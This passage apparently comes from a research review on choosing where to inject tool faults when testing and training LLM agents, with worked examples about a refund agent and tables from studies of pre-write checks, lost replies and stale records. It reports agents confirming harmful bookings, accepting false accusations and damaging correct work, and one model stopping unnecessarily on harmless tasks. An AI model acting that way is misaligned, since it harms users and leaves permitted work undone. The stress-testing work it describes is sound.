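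A read keeps its full entropy score and an edit gets a 60% bonus, so a read outranks an edit if its entropy is more than 1.6 times as high. The weights are also a rough guide to which actions change something. Searching the code through the shell counts as a shell command and gets a weight of 0.75, although it changes nothing. The agent edits a copy of the project and can still correct it, so the edits are not commit points in the strict sense.

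The researchers compared four ways of choosing steps. For the table's last two columns, they used 300 runs and averaged four replays at each chosen step. A step's effect is the size of the difference between the original result and the replayed ones.

| Way of choosing steps | First contact with a file that the correct fix changes | Among the 10% of steps with the largest effects | Average effect |
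|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Evenly spaced | 15% | 11% | 0.11 |
| Entropy only | 30% | 24% | 0.18 |
| Entropy and tool type | 41% | 28% | 0.21 |

Entropy accounts for most of the improvement over random choice, and adding tool type raises the share of high-effect steps by only four percentage points. The larger gain in the first column is weaker evidence, because giving edits a higher score will select more steps at which the agent changes the right file. Agents trained using the combined score also performed better than those trained using entropy or tool type alone.

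After 40 hours of training on the same computer, agents trained with the full method solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Agents trained without replays solved 36.7%. This is good evidence that the replays were worth the time they took, but it doesn't show how much the tool weights contributed, because the two methods differ in much more than the weights.

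The remaining failures suggest what the method may have missed. The table gives the share of all tasks that failed in each way.

| Type of failure | Without replays | With replays |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the wrong place | 21.8% | 23.0% |
| The fix was incomplete | 25.3% | 14.1% |
| The edit broke something else | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Other | 0% | 10.7% |

Training with replays reduced failures from poor edits but not failures from editing the wrong place. An agent usually decides where to edit while it is reading and searching, and the score gives those steps no bonus. The result is only suggestive, because a tenth of all tasks now ended in failures that the program couldn't classify.

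In one of the paper's examples, the selected step is a read. An agent fixing a numerical error opened the test file at its third step, found the relevant constant and solved the task. In the replay, it opened the documentation instead and failed. A single replay may differ by chance, but the example shows how a step with a weight of zero could decide a run.

The formula ranks the refund agent's steps poorly. If the payment and the email both count as edits, the email scores 1.60, the customer search 0.97, the choice of order 0.88 and the payment 0.13, with entropy in bits. The payment scores low despite the bonus for writes because the agent is almost certain what to do at that step. Its entropy is also below the threshold, so the method would never replay it.

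### Evidence from an earlier screen

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) kept the commit point the same and varied where the agent had read the information it needed at that point. The agents handle email and make bookings on a simulated computer. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and another records that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning, and the harm becomes lasting when the agent confirms the booking.

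The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash confirmed the harmful booking. "Thinking" means that the model wrote out its reasoning before each action.

| Where the fact about the person was | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| In the booking site's client record | 62.7% | 39.2% |
| In the request email, quoted from a colleague | 87.3% | 60.4% |
| In the request email, pasted by the sender | 84.0% | 56.0% |
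| In another email that the task didn't require | 98.7% | 92.7% |

All four cases ended with the same click, so rating steps by tool type would give them the same score. The agent almost never opened the other email, so its decision not to look mattered as much as the confirmation. A later version of the model, used with thinking, opened that email in 48% of runs. When it did, it confirmed the harmful booking 14% of the time, compared with 88% when it didn't. The agent may also have been more careful in general in the runs where it opened the email, which would explain part of the difference.

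Zhou and colleagues then restored each run at the review page, where the next click would confirm the booking, and made 3,094 replays from that point. In one version, the agent continued without interruption. In the other, the researchers first asked it whether it should carry out the action on the page.

The question reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without thinking and 11.5 with it. Agents answered that they should stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact was in the client record, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it several screens earlier in the email. The same model could usually identify the problem when it received all the relevant pages together. With thinking, it chose to stop in at least 90% of these harmful tasks and at most 15% of harmless ones.

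The experiment's set-up partly explains this. The agent kept only its two previous screenshots, and the software didn't return its earlier reasoning. By the time it reached the review page, the email's contents had probably disappeared from its input, unless it had mentioned the fact in a reply. An agent with a fuller memory might do better, but forgetting is also a risk in real tasks that are too long for the model's input.

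Not every agent has this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 never confirmed a harmful booking when the information was in one of the first three places, but it also stopped unnecessarily in 20.9% of harmless tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, at its lowest reasoning setting, confirmed 3.6% of the harmful bookings. Excluding two models built specifically to operate computers, the open-weight and other commercial models confirmed between 17.5% and 91.6%.

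### Checks placed before writes

If writes are the critical steps, a check just before them should prevent many failures. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes such a check for customer-service agents. Before a booking, cancellation or other change, a program compares details of the proposed call, such as dates and amounts, with the tool records. A separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. If the call fails the check, the agent receives an explanation and can revise the call up to twice.

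On 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 50% of the time without the check and 72% with it. Its success rate stayed at 50% when the program returned every write once without examining it, which suggests that the content of the check mattered more than the pause. A check that only compared calls with the tool records reached 68%. GPT-4.1 attempted each task once per condition, so 72% and 68% differ by only two tasks.

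In another experiment, a different model played the customer and the agent attempted each task three times. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all three attempts on 26% of tasks without the check, 28% when it had to reconsider every write, and 40% with the full check. For gpt-oss-120b, reconsideration and the full check each raised the figure from 32% to 42%. Some agents may therefore need only a chance to reconsider a write, while others may need to be told what is wrong with it.

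The check also misses many errors. The researchers labelled 260 write calls from development runs and found that 101 were incorrect, but 42 of those broke none of the program's rules. The rules describe the airline's policy, and a call can comply with the policy and still do something the customer didn't want. For example, a refund for the wrong order could have a valid order number and an allowed amount.

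Mao and colleagues tested three protections for falsely accused agents. The first was a written rule, present from the start, that required new evidence before the agent reversed verified work. The second was a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed again. The third was the same gate, used only when the recent conversation showed signs that the agent was giving in or ignoring evidence. The results combine GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four agent programs.

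| Protection | Accepted the false accusation | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Written rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate that responds to warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The gates prevented only slightly more damage than the written rule, which intercepted no actions. Commit points are therefore a good place for a check, but not the only one. Every accusation in this test was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have scored perfectly. The figures don't measure whether a gate lets necessary repairs through, which a useful gate must also do.

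A good place for a check may still be a poor place to inject a fault. The check before the refund agent's payment can catch a mistake from any earlier step, but a fault in the payment tool tests only how the agent handles a problem with the payment.

### When the reply is lost

Some faults can occur only at a commit point. Losing the reply to a payment can lead to a second payment, whereas a lost search reply does little harm.

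*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* tests what happens when a reply is lost or delayed after a write has already taken effect. Three simple versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions each repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, while a fuller version never did. The trials replayed actions that language models had proposed earlier, with no model running, so the difference comes entirely from the software.

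The result also depended on the kind of write. The simple versions produced a duplicate every time they added an alert or updated a ticket, but never when they changed the state of a case. The receiving system first checked that the case was still in its previous state, so once the first request had changed the state, the system rejected the second. Not all the duplicates were harmful, since updating a ticket twice can leave it with the same contents.

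Two safeguards made the fuller version reliable. It gave each action a fixed identifier so that the receiving system could recognise a repeated request, and after a failure it queried that system to find out what had happened. With the second safeguard turned off, the software still produced no duplicates, but on Linux it couldn't determine in any of the 100 trials whether the write had succeeded. With both safeguards on, it resolved every case. The fuller version completed only about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one.

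The study didn't test payments, but the same reasoning applies. A payment service that treats every request as new would behave like the alert log. If the service recognised repeated requests, the refund agent could retry safely, and the loss of 0.29 calculated earlier for a lost reply would fall to about zero. This works only if the second request has the same identifier as the first. It is safest for the surrounding software to supply the identifier, because a model that writes a fresh call might generate a new one.

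A tester should therefore find out how the receiving system handles repeated requests before deciding that a payment step is critical.

### When the state has changed since the agent read it

A write can also be wrong because the agent's information is out of date. Suppose the refund agent reads that an order has not been refunded, and an employee refunds it before the agent does. The agent's payment was correct when planned, but it now refunds the customer a second time. If the employee had only added a note to the order, the payment would still be correct.

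In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) built pairs of harmful and harmless changes for 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting access to a user. A second program made the change between the agent's read and its write. Unprotected writes were unsafe in 45.5% of these trials. That figure reflects the mix of cases, since five of the 11 conditions contained a harmful change and unprotected writes went wrong in all five.

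The researchers then compared several conditions that a database can check at the moment of writing.

| Condition for the write | Harmful changes missed | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | None |
| Nothing in the system has changed | None | All |
| The record has the same version number | None | 80% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | None | None |

The last condition works best, but someone has to list the relevant facts. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that their lists didn't cover, such as a new job that depended on a file the agent was about to delete. The last condition missed all five, while the version number caught three because those changes also altered the record.

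Even a version check can fail if the model supplies the version number. Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record's new version, and 14.7% of the model's decisions led to an unsafe write. The check let no unsafe writes through when the software recorded the number itself.

In a more natural test, 16 programs changed records at random times while agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. When few of the changes were harmless, 66% of unprotected writes were unsafe. When the agent's software reread the record immediately before writing, at most 0.2% were unsafe. Most of the risk therefore came from the pause. Language models often take several seconds to choose an action, which gives other users more time to change a record.

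The agent's response to a blocked write also matters. In these cases, where no retry was safe, agents retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given an outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time when they were told which condition had failed and given the current value. All the models in this experiment were small, so larger ones may respond differently.

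To inject this fault, a tester has to find the write first and then insert the change between the last read that the write depends on and the write itself. The agent can see a change made before that read, and a change made after the write comes too late to affect it.

### How early a run becomes committed

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon a wrong assumption becomes hard to correct. The researchers removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a set point in the run. In some tasks the missing information was about the goal, such as what the user wanted the agent to produce, and in others it was about an input, such as which data source to use.

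The table gives results for MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require several tools. The score is the share of cases where the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
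| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

These runs lasted between six and 20 actions, so 10% is the first or second action. The agent could use information about the goal almost perfectly at that point, but much of the benefit was gone a few actions later. An agent can thus commit to an approach long before its last write. Some of the loss may come from having fewer actions left to redo the work. The samples are also small, with as few as five combinations of task and model for one type of information.

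Late clarification still helped when agents were missing a rule. On software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, they scored 0.81 when they learned the rule after 10% of the run, 0.68 after 90% and 0.56 if they never learned it. This conflicts with the paper's general statement that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. An agent can often apply a rule to work it has already done, whereas a different goal may make that work useless.

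In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are no longer the newest, but their timing shows why a tester might hide or distort information about the goal near the start of a run as well as before a write.

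### Commitments that write nothing

An agent can also end its chance of success by giving up. Besides its check on writes, *Think Before You Act* describes a check on hand-offs, in which the agent transfers the customer to a person or says that nothing more can be done. If required troubleshooting steps remain, the check sends the agent back with a list of them.

The researchers used both checks on telephone-support tasks. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 74.6% to 82.5% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. All eight models improved. The hand-off check probably produced much of the gain, since giving up too early was the main failure in these tasks, but the experiment didn't measure the two checks separately. The gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer, so its size is uncertain.

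Settling on an answer is a similar commitment, as in the actress question that Bigelow and colleagues studied. A research agent makes this commitment when it accepts a plausible search result and stops looking. If a tester put faults only in the tools that write, such an agent would never encounter one.

### What a tool-type rule catches and misses

For the refund agent, a rule that targets writes would select the payment and the email. This helps find lost replies, duplicate payments and actions based on outdated records. But the rule would also inject faults into the email, whose wording doesn't matter. More seriously, it would miss the order list, because that tool only reads data, even though a false date there did more damage in the earlier example than a lost payment reply.

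Evidence from real agents supports the same conclusion. Much of the lasting damage happens at writes, and some capable agents go wrong only there. But in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, tool type added little information beyond entropy, and the bookings in *SEAM* went wrong at very different rates even though the final action was the same. A developer can use tool names to find where harm can become permanent, but not to find the read, the early assumption or the decision to stop looking that made it likely.

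A tester working backwards from a write looks for the steps where the agent reads, or should have read, the values the write contains and the facts that ought to prevent it. For the refund, those values and facts are the customer's identity, the order, the amount and whether somebody has already paid. Hand-offs and final answers need separate attention, because an agent can fail a task there without changing any records.

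## Do faults at critical steps teach or reveal more than faults placed at random?

A developer may inject faults to find an agent's failures, to estimate how often it will fail in use, or to train it to cope with broken tools. Placing faults to serve one aim can undermine another. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) similarly distinguishes discovering failures from measuring average performance, but for ordinary test prompts. Its method gives extra attempts to prompts that showed no failure in a brief first check, to discover failures the check missed.

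Suppose an agent's runs each have 20 steps, one of them a payment, and each run contains one fault. The run fails 40% of the time if the fault hits the payment and 2% of the time if it hits any other step.

### Finding failures

If a tester picks the step at random, the failure rate is (0.40 + 19 × 0.02)/20, or 3.9%, and finding one failure takes about 26 runs on average. Always disturbing the payment reduces that to 2.5 runs. But under random placement, faults at the other 19 steps cause 49% of the failures, and a tester who disturbs only the payment misses them.

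The best-known demonstration of aimed testing is from 2023 and concerns cars, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to make a self-driving car crash. Every 0.1 seconds, a network chose a lane change or an acceleration for each of the eight nearest cars. The network received a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise.

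Most of the time, no manoeuvre could lead to a crash soon afterwards. The researchers identified the critical states by cautiously estimating the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. They deleted all other states from the training data and joined the critical ones, so that the final reward passed directly from one critical state to the one before it. This removed 99.3% of the steps and 80.5% of the runs. A network trained on all the data made no progress, while one trained only on the critical states learned to cause crashes.

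The result shows that an attacker can learn better from critical steps alone. However, Feng and colleagues could calculate criticality from the positions and speeds of cars, and there is no comparable formula for a refund.

Disturbing an agent only at isolated critical moments sometimes does too little damage, probably because the agent can recover between disturbances. *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Krish and Rahmati, 2025) reports such cases. It also tests an attack, SequΛ, that disturbs only a short series of consecutive steps. On simulated robots, this attack did as much damage as attacks spread over separate moments.

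For an agent that uses tools, the equivalent of a window is an outage that lasts several calls. If the payment service and the account lookup fail together, the refund agent can't check whether the money has moved. A tester who disturbs one call at a time would never create this situation.

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang and colleagues disturbed the early, middle or late part of runs by language models from four families. For most of the models, disturbances in the middle lowered performance the most. The researchers suggest that agents are still cautious at the start and have few choices left at the end, but readily accept a bad reply as fact in the middle. If so, random placement wastes many faults on the start and end of the run. But the experiment compared whole thirds of a run, so it doesn't show whether a few critical steps caused the difference.

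The source of the disturbed information matters as well as the timing. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested disturbances to four targets with three types of corruption, and found that performance depended more on the target than on the type. The type can still change which tasks look fragile. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, wrong content made 99.6% of runs fail in one kind of task, while incomplete content made 53.0% fail. In another kind of task, wrong content made only 3.1% of runs fail, while incomplete content made all of them fail. A tester should therefore measure how critical a step is by using the same fault they plan to inject there.

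### Estimating how often an agent fails

Aimed faults make an agent look less reliable than it is. In a 20-step run, if a fault at the payment causes failure 40% of the time and a fault at any other step 2% of the time, faults placed uniformly at random give a failure rate of 3.9%. If the tester puts half the faults at the payment and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19 steps, the rate rises to 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 21%.

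The tester can correct for this. Suppose that in ordinary use a fault hits step i with probability p_i, and that the run then fails with probability f_i. The rate we want is

F = Σ p_i · f_i

If the tester puts the fault at step i with probability q_i instead, the share of failed runs approaches Σ q_i · f_i. Multiplying and dividing each term of F by q_i gives

F = Σ q_i · (p_i / q_i) · f_i

Each failed run should therefore count as p_i/q_i failures, where i is the step the fault hit. Statisticians call this importance sampling. In the example, p_i is 0.05 at every step, while q_i is 0.5 at the payment and about 0.026 elsewhere. In 1,000 runs, the tester would expect:

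| Where the fault hits | Runs | Failures | Weight (p/q) | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment | 500 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Another step | 500 | 10 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 | | 39 |

The weighted total gives the correct rate of 3.9%. The tester also sees five times as many failures as with random placement, but the estimate is hardly more precise. Its standard error is 0.60 percentage points, compared with 0.61 for random placement, because nearly half of the estimate now rests on about ten failures. The variance per run is

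Σ p_i² · f_i / q_i − F²

and it is smallest when q_i is proportional to p_i · √f_i. For this agent, the best share of faults at the payment is only 19%, which would reduce the number of runs needed by about 31%. With 80% of the faults at the payment, the tester would need 2.4 times as many runs as with random placement.

Aiming saves much more when failures are rare and concentrated. In a simulation of short drives on a two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 tests to reach the same precision as 190 million tests in ordinary traffic. Their aimed traffic caused a crash in about one test in 300, compared with one in six million in ordinary traffic, so they counted each crash as about 1/20,000 of a crash on average. Drives of 25 kilometres still needed about 940 times fewer tests. Almost every drive of that length contained a critical moment, but more than 99% of the steps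 were uncritical.

Language models' failures can also cluster on certain inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. For one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. The researchers first sampled versions at random, then shifted the sampling several times towards those the model got wrong. In the best case, this required 156 times fewer model answers than random sampling. These were single questions without tools, so the saving for agents could be very different.

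The correction works only if every step that can cause a failure has some chance of receiving a fault. If the tester in the example disturbed only the payment, the corrected estimate would approach 2.0% rather than 3.9%, however many runs were added. Kim and colleagues avoid this by mixing in some cases from the original distribution. If a fifth of the faults follow the natural probabilities, no failure can have a weight above 5.

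Several faults in one run make the correction harder, because the weights multiply. Suppose each of 40 calls fails 1% of the time in use and 10% of the time in the test. A run with no faults then has a weight of (0.99/0.90)⁴⁰, or about 45, and a run with four faults has a weight of about 0.003, so a few runs would dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues reduce this problem by changing the behaviour of selected cars only at selected moments.

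The tester also has to know p, and real services fail at different rates. A company could estimate the probabilities from its logs. Without such estimates, even faults that are spread evenly measure reliability only under an assumed pattern of failures.

### How current tests choose the step

Many tests place faults at random. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta injects faults at random across all tool calls, at a rate of 15% to 20% in the main experiments. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), the ARE platform gives each tool a random probability of failure in the benchmark Gaia2. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* gives every method the same random schedule of faults, which makes the comparison between methods fairer but doesn't show which steps matter.

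Kraishan instead used a fixed rule that places the fault at the first suitable call at or after step T/2, rounded down, where T is the number of user messages. Because an agent often makes several calls per message, this is usually before the middle of the run. Of the faults that fired, 42.1% did so at the first or second step, while the reference solutions had a median of seven calls.

The rule also placed faults at different steps depending on their type. Timeouts and wrong values typically hit the second step, but missing tools and renamed parameters hit the fifth, because the injector had to wait for the agent to call a particular tool. Missing tools were the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. Their late position may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, since renamed parameters came equally late and had no clear effect.

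Other tests let the developer decide where to place the fault. The injector in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) has settings for the part of the system to disturb, the input and the call number. A developer could aim it at critical steps, but would first have to know which steps those are. None of these designs includes a way to choose a step by measuring how much a fault there would change the result.

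### What the agent could still see

Two runs with the same fault at the same step may not test the same ability. He et al. studied this in *SSCBench* with 1,191 disturbed runs. In one of its faults, the agent receives a false "success" message for an airline change, which it can detect only by choosing to reread the reservation.

In the main analysis, the agent relied on the false reply in 101 of the 141 runs with this fault. It had already seen the unchanged reservation in 17 of those 101 runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. The agent therefore disregarded evidence it had in only 17 runs, and in the other 84 it acted without checking first.

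In all 29 of its runs, GPT-5.6-Luna had seen the unchanged reservation before it first used the false reply, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had done so in none of its 30. When the researchers removed a cue to reread the reservation, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false reply in all 115, up from 76. A small change to the interface therefore changed the result, even though the fault and its position stayed the same.

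He and colleagues accept a test case only if the agent has a permitted way to find contrary evidence before it uses the false information. They also recommend reporting how many failed runs contained such evidence and when the agent saw it. For the refund agent, wrong dates in the order list are a fair test of judgement if the customer's message also gives the date of purchase. If the order list is the only source of dates, the test shows how much damage wrong dates do, but not whether the agent handles evidence well.

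An agent's final message is a poor measure of recovery. The agent still repeated the false claim at the end of 14 of the 17 runs with early evidence, but no longer made it at the end of 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence. Correcting a statement doesn't undo an action, so a test should check the agent's message and the shop's records separately.

### Training with aimed faults

No published study seems to compare aimed and random tool faults as training for language-model agents. The closest direct comparison comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) trained teams of agents while an attacker forced one randomly chosen agent to take a harmful action, then did the same to the teammates that reacted most.

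A planning model times the attack by predicting how much value the team would lose if the attack began now or at any of the next 19 steps. A softmax turns these predictions into probabilities of starting the attack at each step. Suppose the team would lose 3 points more from an attack now than from one at any later step. At a temperature of 1, the probability of attacking now would be 51%, but at a temperature of 10 it would be 7%, close to the 5% of a random choice. Attacks timed this way did more damage than attacks at random steps, and teams trained against them became more robust.

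This supports aiming faults at critical steps, but the attacker changed the agents' actions, not their tools. *RICE* and *Verified Critical Step Optimization* also show that practice at critical steps can help, but not that faults there help. Random placement is a reasonable alternative too, since Chen and colleagues improved results on both ordinary and noisy tests without aiming at critical steps.

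Training on artificial mistakes can also fail to teach models to correct themselves. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted one to four errors at random positions in a fifth of the training solutions for multiplication and sudoku. After each error, the solution recognized and corrected it. The three small models trained this way did not learn the intended skill. The study had no comparison group trained on aimed errors, so random placement may not be the cause. The training may have failed because the inserted errors differed from the models' own.

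Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, give a reason to be careful about disturbing sensitive places. During reinforcement learning, they disturbed the model itself, rather than its tools or particular steps, by multiplying the signals in its internal channels by random noise. They used less noise in channels where noise had a large effect on learning, and increased the noise when the model seemed able to improve quickly. The table shows the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the simulated shop WebShop, averaged over three training runs.

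| Noise during training | Undisturbed | Noise in the test | 20% of channels removed | Weights rounded to 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 18.7% | 2.3% | 45.2% |
| Equal in all channels | 50.6% | 17.9% | 0.3% | 39.8% |
| Aimed to do the most harm | 52.3% | 15.2% | 0.6% | 34.9% |
| Less in sensitive channels | 60.0% | 30.1% | 12.4% | 55.7% |

The aimed noise was set weaker than the other kinds because performance collapsed when it was equally strong. Reducing noise in sensitive channels worked better than either alternative, although the three-point gain on the undisturbed test is within the variation between training runs. These results show that disturbances aimed at a weak point can prevent a model from learning, but they don't show where to put tool faults, because a sensitive channel is not a critical step.

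The most damaging fault may be a poor one to train on for a simpler reason. Many training methods run the same task several times and learn from the differences between good and bad results. If the payment reply is lost, the refund agent succeeds with probability 0.67, so a group of eight runs from that point has a 96% chance of containing both successes and failures. If the payment times out before any money moves, the probability is 0.95, and only about a third of groups contain both. If the payment service never recovers, every run fails, so there are no differences to learn from.

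Aiming faults at critical steps has risks. An agent that meets faults only at writes may learn to check its payments carefully but still trust every search result. If every payment fault in training is a timeout before the money moves, the agent may also learn to always retry. It would then issue a refund twice when the first one went through and only the reply was lost.

Critical steps also change as the agent improves. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) argues that a fixed collection of errors stops matching an agent's mistakes as the agent learns. Its method takes the agent's latest failed tool calls, adds a simulated error message to each, and lets the agent try several ways to recover. This raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a multi-turn test of tool use from 42.75% to 46.75%. *SENTINEL* (2026) similarly builds new training tasks from the current agent's failures.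 Neither paper isolates the effect of placing tool faults at critical steps.

### Choosing faults for the refund agent

The procedure below is an inference from this evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts with a shortlist of steps because replaying a 40-step run 16 times from every step takes as much computation as 328 complete runs. If three of the 40 steps are critical, 328 runs with one randomly placed fault each would hit a critical step about 25 times. Scoring every step is therefore worthwhile only if the tester can reuse the results.

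To make a shortlist, the tester starts with the tools that have lasting effects, the payment and the email, and then works backwards to the customer search and the order list, which supply their contents. These reads are worth including because in 71 of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the first thing to go wrong was the agent's information about the task, such as a plan or a belief about what a web page showed.

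The tester then samples the agent's next action several times and compares only the tools and arguments to find uncertain steps, such as the choice of order. A step should stay on the list if either its tool type or its uncertainty raises concern. Multiplying scores for the two, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* does, would rank the payment last.

A tester can confirm by replay which faults cause large losses. Suppose the tester tries the four faults from the earlier example: a search timeout, wrong dates in the order list, a payment timeout before any money moves, and a lost payment reply. Sixteen replays of each fault, plus 16 fault-free replays from each of the three starting states, make 112 in total. Only the wrong dates and the lost reply cause large losses (0.35 and 0.29). These estimates have standard errors of about 0.16 and 0.13, so the tester should measure both again.

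The tester should also vary what recovery requires. *Bench2Robust* (2026) controls whether the agent must retry, must switch tools, or cannot succeed.

Some test faults should still be placed at random. Of every ten, eight could go to the order list and the payment reply, and two to steps drawn at random. The random faults keep the p/q correction usable and can reveal steps that the shortlist missed. For an agent with 40 steps, 200 random faults would have an 87% chance of exposing a given step where 40% of faults are fatal. The exact share is a matter of judgement, and a tester who mainly wants to estimate the failure rate should use more random faults.

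In training, it seems sensible to leave at least half of the runs undisturbed, as Chen and colleagues do, and to mix both kinds of payment fault so that the agent has to check before it pays again. Some combinations of step and fault should appear only in the final test, because otherwise a good score may mean only that the agent has memorised where the faults occur.

**Training can change which steps are critical, so the steps should be scored again afterward.** If the agent learns to check the account before paying again, a lost reply will do much less damage than wrong dates, so most of the aimed faults should move to the order list. Once the agent learns to compare dates with the customer's message, the most damaging fault may be one outside the original four, such as a search that returns somebody else's record.
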